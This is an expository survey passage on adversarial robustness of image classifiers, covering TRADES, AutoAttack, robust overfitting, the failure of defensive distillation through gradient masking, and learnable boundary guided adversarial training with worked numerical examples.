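# Knowledge distillation in adversarial training: helper networks, learned boundaries and robust accuracy

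## Adversarial training, its cost in accuracy, and what a teacher network can add

Adversarial training is the standard way to defend image classifiers against small, deliberately misleading changes to their input. The network learns from altered images instead of, or alongside, ordinary ones. This works fairly well, but the resulting network makes more mistakes on ordinary images than a conventionally trained one. Knowledge distillation methods try to reduce these extra mistakes by using the outputs of a second network, a teacher or helper, as training targets.

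### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An image classifier takes pixel values $x$ and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier picks the most probable class. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the correct class has nearly all the probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

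An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the limit on the size of the change. Most experiments in this field let each pixel value change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale, and people hardly notice a change that small. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

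Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The maximisation is the attacker's problem: find the change $\delta$, within the budget, that raises the loss $L$ the most. The minimisation is the trainer's: choose parameters that keep even this worst-case loss low. Nobody has an exact and affordable solution to the attacker's problem for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

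$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and drops the size, so every pixel value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back within that limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 for each training image and updated the network on the altered image instead of the clean one.

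With ordinary training, their network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this by about eight points, to 87.3%, but the network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. By comparison, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, measured 0.8% for a conventionally trained network under the same kind of 20-step attack. The loss in clean accuracy has since shrunk but not disappeared. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and standard models, the ten most robust models on each benchmark track have a clean accuracy 4.6 to 15.1 points below that of the median standard model.

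### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the trainer a dial for this exchange. They split a network's robust error into its ordinary error on clean images and a "boundary error", the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each. In the notation that later work has settled on, the loss is

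$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x')\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's vector of probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as $1/\lambda$ and allowed other losses in the penalty. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL term penalises outputs that change under attack, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

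Raising $\beta$ increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. For a small network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at $\beta = 0.1$, 87.0% and 44.7% at $\beta = 1$, and 81.7% and 50.6% at $\beta = 5$. The trade-off gets steadily worse as $\beta$ grows. Going from 4 to 5 gained 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy. With a larger network and $\beta = 6$, now the usual setting, they reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under 20-step PGD.

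The penalty's target for the attacked image is the network's own output on the clean image, even when that output is wrong, because the penalty does not use the correct label $y$.

### Benchmarks, AutoAttack and robust overfitting

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, each with 500 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. ResNet-18, the usual small network, has 18 layers with shortcut connections and about 11 million parameters. WideResNets keep the shortcuts and widen the layers. WRN-34-10, the usual large network, is 34 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design, with about 46 million parameters.

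A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since the attack may have missed some adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to tighten this bound without manual tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. The first is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its step size when progress stalls. The second applies the same procedure to a different loss and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the network's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

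There are several reasons why AutoAttack usually gives a lower figure than PGD alone. A fixed step size often leaves PGD stuck at a mediocre solution, and running it for longer does not help much. The cross-entropy loss has a weakness of its own: when $p_y$ is almost exactly 1, its gradient is almost exactly 0, and PGD has no direction to follow. A network can reach that state by multiplying all its logits by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker. Croce and Hein's replacement loss divides one difference of logits by another,

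$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, so that any common scale cancels. On one published defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, the cross-entropy attack left 79.7% robust accuracy and AutoAttack left 40.2%. Finally, different attacks succeed on different images, and AutoAttack counts every success.

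AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. Plain adversarial training lost only about three points, falling from 47.0% to 44.0% for the Mądry model and from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES. But many newer methods have reported gains of less than three points, so a small improvement under PGD alone is weak evidence. AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

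When training stops matters even more than the choice of attack. Longer training seldom hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does in adversarial training. Late in training, robust accuracy falls on test images while it still rises on training images, an effect they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and finished at 48.6%. When they reran TRADES, it fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They also found that plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, matched the robust accuracy that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES, although they chose that point using the test set, which inflates the number somewhat. Comparing a new method's peak with a baseline's final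 result can therefore show a gain of eight points that comes only from the difference in stopping points.

### Whether the cost is inherent

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that the conflict can lie in the data. They constructed a two-class problem in which one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, while many weak features each lean very slightly towards the correct label. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who can shift every feature by twice that slight lean makes all the weak features lean towards the wrong label. They proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ on this problem has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, even with unlimited training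 data. If networks get part of their accuracy on photographs from similarly fragile features, robust training has to remove that part.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image datasets do not resemble this problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, while the usual budget is 0.031. When classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is always right, even after any change up to $r$. A robust and accurate classifier therefore exists, and Yang and colleagues blamed training methods for failing to find it. Their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. They also tested dropout, which switches off random units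 during training. Adding it to TRADES at $\beta = 6$ raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and barely changed clean accuracy.

Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the loss of clean accuracy to limited data. They showed that extra, correctly labelled examples can make a model worse even when the true rule is linear. Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and a model with no data on either feature sets both weights to 0. Adding a training point in which both features equal 1 requires only that the weights sum to 1, and the simplest fit is one half each. The first weight is now closer to its true value but the second is further away, so total error rises if the test data vary mostly along the second feature. More data would correct this, and on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training did shrink as the number of labelled images grew.

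The existence proof is limited because its classifier has to know where every possible image of each class lies. Given only a training set, the classifier becomes close to nearest-neighbour matching of raw pixels, which does badly on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that a perfect classifier might exist, but pointed out that trained networks might still rely on fragile features. Theorists have not settled what causes the trade-off. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes it, in the models it analyses, entirely to non-robust features. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the classifiers are too simple for the robust task.

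In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, in which a conventionally trained network labels a pool of unlabelled images and a new network then trains adversarially on these together with the original data. With 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%, so plain adversarial training had been well short of what is achievable on both measures. Clean accuracy was still 3.4 points below the 95.2% of standard training, and the paper lists as an open question whether enough unlabelled data would close the gap. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain a second network could deliver without the extra images.

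### Distillation and soft labels

In robust self-training, the second network supplies labels for images that had none. A second network can also supply better labels for images that already have one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed this idea to compress large models into small ones. A large trained network, the teacher, assigns class probabilities to each training image, and a smaller network, the student, learns to match them. These probabilities are called a soft label because they are spread over several classes, whereas a hard label gives one class all the probability.

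Trained networks tend to be so confident that their probabilities look almost like hard labels. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take a photograph of a dog for which the teacher's logits are 8 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for truck.

| Target | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
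| Soft label, $T=1$ | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Soft label, $T=4$ | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The soft labels also show that this dog looks more like a cat than a truck. At temperature 1 the probabilities of cat and truck are both tiny, but at temperature 4 the difference between them is easy to see. Suppose one student has the teacher's exact logits and a second has the same logits with the values for cat and truck swapped. Their hard-label losses are identical, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of dog, which the swap leaves unchanged. The KL divergence from the teacher is zero for the first student, but for the second it is 0.07 at temperature 1 and 0.15 at temperature 4.

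The student's loss is usually a weighted sum of this divergence and the ordinary cross-entropy with the hard label. Since the gradients from soft labels shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, Hinton and colleagues multiplied the divergence by $T^2$ to keep the two terms in balance when the temperature changes. They also showed that at very high temperatures, if each set of logits is centred on zero, matching probabilities amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits. Some methods skip the softmax and compare logits directly.

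Their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows how much a student can learn this way. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on hard labels without regularisation made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias value, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

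Soft labels have a property relevant to robustness, which is that they can reflect how ambiguous an image is. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that high probabilities for several classes can mean that an image lies near the boundary between them. Training with hard labels pushes the network toward full confidence everywhere within the budget around every image, even an ambiguous one, while soft labels can set a lower target where the classes are close.

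TRADES already contains a kind of distillation in which the network is its own teacher, because its output on the clean image serves as the soft label for the attacked one. The obvious next step is to take that label from a better network. A clean teacher, trained only on unmodified images, has the clean accuracy that the student lacks, but its accuracy collapses when it is attacked directly. A robust teacher has gone through adversarial training, so its outputs on attacked images are more useful, but it has already lost some of the clean accuracy that the student is meant to keep. Learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT) trains a clean network alongside the robust one, and helper-based adversarial training (HAT) uses a clean network to label extra examples. Both came after a simpler method, defensive distillation, which relied on soft labels at a high temperature and used no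 adversarial examples.

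## Defensive distillation and why it failed

Defensive distillation was the first attempt to make a classifier robust by training it on another network's outputs. It barely reduced clean accuracy, and early tests suggested it stopped nearly all attacks. Within a year, two other researchers found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

### The procedure

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used soft labels and temperature from ordinary distillation to train a second network that was meant to be harder to fool. Both networks had the same design, whereas Hinton and colleagues had wanted the second network to be smaller.

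The defender first trains a network on the usual hard labels, dividing its logits by a high temperature $T$, such as 20, before the softmax. The defender then runs every training image through this network at the same temperature and records the probabilities as soft labels. The second network learns from these labels, again at temperature $T$, by minimising

$$-\sum_k q_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the first network's vector of probabilities and $p(x)$ is the second's. Finally, the defender discards the first network and deploys the second at temperature 1.

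Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on soft labels to fit each training image less tightly, and so to react less to small changes to that image.

The loss is lowest when the second network reproduces the first one's probabilities exactly, which would make it just as easy to fool. Papernot and colleagues recognised that the second network should in theory converge to the first, but argued that real training, with limited data and imperfect optimisation, doesn't get that far.

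### The reported results

They tested nine-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack used gradients to pick up to 112 input values per image and changed each by a large amount. It therefore limited how many values could change, whereas the 8/255 limit restricts how much each pixel can change. For each dataset, they took 100 test images and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

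| Temperature in training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 points at any temperature, whereas Mądry and colleagues later lost eight points to adversarial training. A second attack seemed to confirm that the defense worked. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tried the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, distillation at $T = 100$ reduced the attack's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

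The original paper warned that other attacks might still work. But it argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt.

### Why the network looked robust

Take two classes, and let $g$ be the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of the wrong one. The probability of the correct class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, and it responds to a pixel value $x_j$ at the rate

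$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\, p(1-p)\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}$$

Papernot and colleagues used the general version of this formula to argue that a higher temperature makes the network less sensitive when the logits are fixed. This is right for a gap of 2, where the factor in front of $\partial g/\partial x_j$ falls from 0.105 at $T = 1$ to 0.012 at $T = 20$. They expected the trained weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, but called this an intuition that needed more formal analysis.

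Training rewards confident correct answers, so a network whose logits are divided by 20 can compensate by making them about 20 times larger. Suppose an ordinary network has a gap of 2 between two logits on some image. The distilled network learns a gap of 40, which the division reduces to 2 during training. At deployment the logits are no longer divided, so the gap stays at 40.

| Network | Logit gap | Temperature | Probability of the wrong class | Sensitivity |
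|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.105 |
| Distilled, in training | 40 | 20 | 11.9% | 0.105 |
| Distilled, deployed | 40 | 1 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{-17}$ |

Sensitivity here means the rate at which $p$ changes per unit that the same pixel change would move the ordinary network's gap. That pixel change moves the distilled network's gap 20 times as far, which cancels the factor $1/T$ during training, so the temperature does not make the network smoother. At deployment the softmax saturates because $p$ is so close to 1 that pixel changes barely affect it, and the sensitivity is about $10^{15}$ times smaller than during training. At $T = 100$ the gap would be 200 and the wrong class would have a probability of about $10^{-87}$. That is far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to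 zero, and a gradient attack stalls.

In this example, the image is just as easy to misclassify after distillation. The classifier picks the class with the larger logit, and a pixel change that reduces the ordinary network's logit gap from 2 to 0 also reduces the distilled network's gap from 40 to 0. The margin, the distance from the image to the decision boundary, is therefore the same for both networks.

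Several of the original measurements fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images at $T = 100$, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign of a smoother classifier. They also reported that confidence rose with temperature, reaching 81.06% at $T = 20$ on a measure that counts wrong answers as zero. Since that network classified 81.39% of the images correctly, its average confidence on those images must have been about 99.6%.

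In one control experiment, they trained an MNIST network without distillation on labels that gave 0.9 to the correct class and the same small value to every other class. The attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They attributed the distilled network's greater robustness to the information about similar classes that only a real network's soft labels contain. But a target of 0.9 also discourages very large logit gaps, so the attack may have succeeded because this network was unlikely to saturate.

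### The refutation

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examines why the original attack failed against distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits on MNIST and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$. They then adapted the attack, mainly by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing gradients. The adapted attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, compared with 0.45% for the unmodified attack, and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It also succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, though Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for distilled ones.

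A month later, a longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced attacks that compare logits directly, so a saturated softmax doesn't hinder them. The attacks found adversarial examples for 100% of the images on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, under each of three measures of how much an image was changed.

The 100% success rate includes every successful attack, however large the change to the image, so the size of the changes also matters. When the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen wrong class on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.013 for the ordinary network and 0.023 for the distilled one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Distillation may therefore have helped a little, but 0.023 is still within the now usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. On MNIST, the averages were 0.16 for the ordinary network and 0.18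 for the distilled one.

The most direct evidence against the defence came from Carlini and Wagner, who trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old attack's success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With the new attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, practically zero, so raising the temperature had disabled the old attack without increasing the margin.

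An attacker could also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and several co-authors had found this themselves some months earlier, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They trained a substitute network to imitate the distilled one, using only the labels it returned, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. Many of these fooled the distilled network at all three temperatures tested. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) later broke the defence with an attack that needs only the predicted class and uses no gradients at all.

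Saturation doesn't fully explain why the distilled network resisted attacks. Dividing the logits by $T$ should also have made the fast gradient sign method work, but the attack still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method. Their revised version kept the temperature at 1, added an extra class for suspicious inputs, and used labels that reflected the first network's uncertainty. They tested it only on MNIST, where some attacks still succeeded, and called the evaluation preliminary.

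### Gradient masking and adaptive evaluation

Defensive distillation is the standard example of gradient masking, a term introduced in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that make a model's gradients useless to an attacker but leave its adversarial examples in place. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded that, because these examples remain, an attacker can get around any such defence by computing them on a substitute model.

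*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists signs of gradient masking. The first is that an attack without access to the network's gradients beats one that has them. Others are that a single large step beats many small ones, that the attack's success rate fails to rise with the perturbation budget or to reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, and that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Defensive distillation had shown the first sign by early 2016, when attacks through the substitute network worked better than a direct attack.

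Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the other two, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks.

These failures led to the rule that a defence must be tested with adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who knows how it works and is limited only by the agreed budget and access. Papernot and colleagues had tested defensive distillation with an attack designed for undefended networks, so their results showed only that the defence stopped that attack.

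Adaptive evaluation is hard to do well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the share of new defences tested adaptively had grown from almost none in 2017 to nearly all. They then attacked thirteen recent defences, most of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The original researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on its checklist.

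AutoAttack uses fixed settings, so it is not a fully adaptive attack, but its scale-free loss and gradient-free Square Attack account for the weakness that made defensive distillation fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the call for better evaluation.

### What later distillation methods do differently

Defensive distillation minimises a loss computed only on clean images $x$. The loss includes no perturbed image $x + \delta$ and no maximisation over the perturbation budget, so it does not directly push the decision boundary away from the data. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel still considered training without adversarial examples the method's most appealing feature, because it makes the defence less likely to be tied to one way of generating them. They also suggested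 combining defensive distillation with adversarial training.

Later methods, including LBGAT and HAT, keep adversarial training, so the student still learns from images altered by an attack, but a second network supplies some of the labels or outputs it must match. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent research as showing that adversarial training is the source of robustness, while distillation efficiently transfers it to a student.

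Adding another defence to adversarial training does not always help. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR 2018 defences, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in many combined defences. A distillation method therefore needs to be compared with plain adversarial training, under an attack strong enough to reveal any loss of robustness.

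## Learnable boundary guided adversarial training: a clean network trained alongside the robust one

Learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT) uses the same attack as ordinary adversarial training but trains the network to match a different target on each attacked image. Instead of the correct label, the target is the set of logits that a second network, which is given only clean images, computes for the original image. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, designed the method to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. It recovers a good deal, especially on CIFAR-100, but its effect on robust accuracy is much smaller and depends on the attack used to measure it.

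### A frozen clean network as the target

The simpler version, boundary guided adversarial training (BGAT), starts with a clean network that has finished training and stays fixed. Let $c(x)$ be its $K$ logits on a clean image $x$, and $r(x')$ the robust network's logits on the attacked image $x'$. The robust network starts from random weights and minimises the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x') - c_k(x)\big)^2$$

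This loss does not include the correct label. The label influences the robust network indirectly, through the clean network, which is trained on labels, and through the PGD attack, which changes the input to raise the cross-entropy with the label.

In TRADES the robust network supplies its own target, but BGAT takes the target from a separate network that makes far fewer mistakes on clean images. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a conventionally trained WRN-34-10 correctly classified 95.80% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 78.76% of clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 84.92% and 56.50% for TRADES. The conventionally trained network's accuracy under PGD was 0% on both datasets, but this does not affect the targets because BGAT gives the clean network only unattacked images.

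The squared error also sets a finite target for the robust network's logits. It is zero when they match the clean network's logits and rises if they overshoot, whereas hard labels always reward more confidence. If the clean network's logit for dog is three units above its logit for cat, widening the robust network's gap from three units to four doesn't reduce the error.

The robust network may be unable to match the clean network's logits, even though they are finite. The clean network was trained without regard for attacks, while the robust network has to reproduce its logits on the worst perturbed image that PGD can find within the budget. Cui and colleagues reasoned that a fixed clean network's class boundary suits clean images well but might not be the best one for robustness, so LBGAT trains the clean network alongside the robust one.

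### Training both networks together

In LBGAT, the two networks jointly minimise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x') - c_k(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(c(x)), y\big)$$

The squared error now sends gradients to both networks and pulls their logits towards each other. The cross-entropy applies only to the clean network and trains it to classify correctly. Without the cross-entropy, the two networks could match perfectly by giving every image the same logits. Cui and colleagues weighted the two terms equally and initialized both networks randomly.

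Each training step uses a batch of 128 images. PGD perturbs them to attack the robust network, taking ten steps of size 0.007 within the usual budget of 0.031. The clean network processes the original images, and the robust network processes the attacked ones. The trainer computes the loss from the two sets of logits and the labels, then updates both networks. Training runs for 100 epochs, with learning rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90. Only the robust network is used after training.

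The clean network in most of the experiments was a ResNet-18, much smaller than the WRN-34-10 it guided. It adds little computation to training. Every batch needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the large network, ten for the attack and one for the update, and LBGAT adds one pass through the small network.

A single update shows how the networks affect each other. Suppose the image is a dog, and the attack has made the robust network favour cat. The clean network's logits for dog, cat and truck are 4, 1 and 0, and the robust network's are 1, 2 and 0. The mean squared error is $(3^2 + 1^2 + 0^2)/3 = 3.33$. Its gradient with respect to each robust logit is $\tfrac{2}{3}(r_k - c_k)$, which gives −2, 0.67 and 0. The gradient for the clean logits is the same three values with the opposite sign, plus the gradient of the clean network's own cross-entropy. This second gradient is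 the clean network's probability for each class minus the hard label, which gives −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. Real training updates the weights, which changes the logits only indirectly, but a step of 0.3 taken directly on the logits is a reasonable approximation.

| | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network, before | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robust network, before | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Clean network, after | 3.42 | 1.19 | −0.01 |
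| Robust network, after | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0 |

The robust network now scores dog almost as high as its top class, and the clean network's probability for dog has fallen from 93.6% to 87.7%. The mean squared error has dropped to 1.23. Under BGAT, the robust network would have changed in the same way, but the clean network's logits would have stayed at 4, 1 and 0, and the error would still be 2.13.

The cross-entropy gradient pushes the clean network's dog logit up with magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability for dog, so the push is at most 1. The squared-error gradient pulls the logit down with magnitude $\tfrac{2}{3}d$, where $d$ is its lead over the robust network's dog logit under attack. The two balance at $d = 1.5(1-p)$, which is a lead of only 0.15 when $p$ is 0.9. The clean network's logit therefore cannot get far ahead of the robust network's, whereas a frozen clean network's logit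 could be ahead by any amount.

### Frozen and learned targets compared

Cui and colleagues first compared both methods with plain adversarial training, using a 20-step PGD attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
| BGAT | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| LBGAT | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |

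Both methods beat plain adversarial training on clean and robust accuracy. BGAT has higher clean accuracy than LBGAT but lower robust accuracy, which is what Cui and colleagues expected if joint training adapts the clean network's boundary to suit the robust network.

But BGAT used an ensemble of a WideResNet and an InceptionResNetV2 as its clean network, while LBGAT used one ResNet-18. The comparison therefore changes the size, design and number of clean networks as well as whether they keep learning. The ensemble could account for some of BGAT's advantage on clean images, and we can't tell how much of LBGAT's four-point lead under PGD on CIFAR-100 comes from the learned boundary.

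There is a better controlled comparison for TRAIN, a related method that tries to preserve the clean network's pattern of similarities between images. The *Supplementary Material for Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, the robust network reached 65.15% clean accuracy and 24.91% under AutoAttack with a frozen clean network, and 66.39% and 25.81% when the two were trained together. Joint training helped a little even though the robust network does not influence the clean one in TRAIN. The proposed explanation is that networks trained together have more similar internal representations, which makes matching easier.

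LBGAT may also benefit from training the two networks at the same time. The clean network starts from random weights, so its logits are modest at first and more confident later, which gives the robust network a target roughly suited to each stage of its own training. This would help even if the final boundary were no more "robustness-friendly" than a frozen network's. An LBGAT run in which the clean network trains at the same time but receives no gradient from the squared error would separate the effect of timing from that of the learned boundary. The TRAIN supplement remarks that LBGAT becomes hard to optimise when the clean network stays independent, which suggests that this gradient matters as well.

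### Combining LBGAT with logit pairing and TRADES

LBGAT replaces only the loss term that teaches the robust network the right answer, so it can be combined with methods that add a separate penalty. One such method, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), adds a penalty to plain adversarial training equal to the squared difference between the same network's logits on a clean image and on its attacked version. Cui and colleagues kept that penalty, with a weight of 1, and replaced the cross-entropy with their own loss.

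On CIFAR-100, ALP alone had 59.75% clean accuracy and 28.94% under PGD. Adding BGAT raised these to 63.46% and 31.27%, while adding LBGAT instead raised them to 62.67% and 35.25%. The effect on CIFAR-10 was smaller. LBGAT improved ALP's robust accuracy from 54.59% to 57.60%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.55% to 85.05%.

The combination with TRADES works the same way. The boundary-guided loss replaces the cross-entropy on clean images, and the KL penalty between the robust network's two outputs stays. Cui and colleagues call the weight of this penalty $\alpha$ (it is $\beta$ in the usual TRADES loss), and their best-known results use $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 6$.

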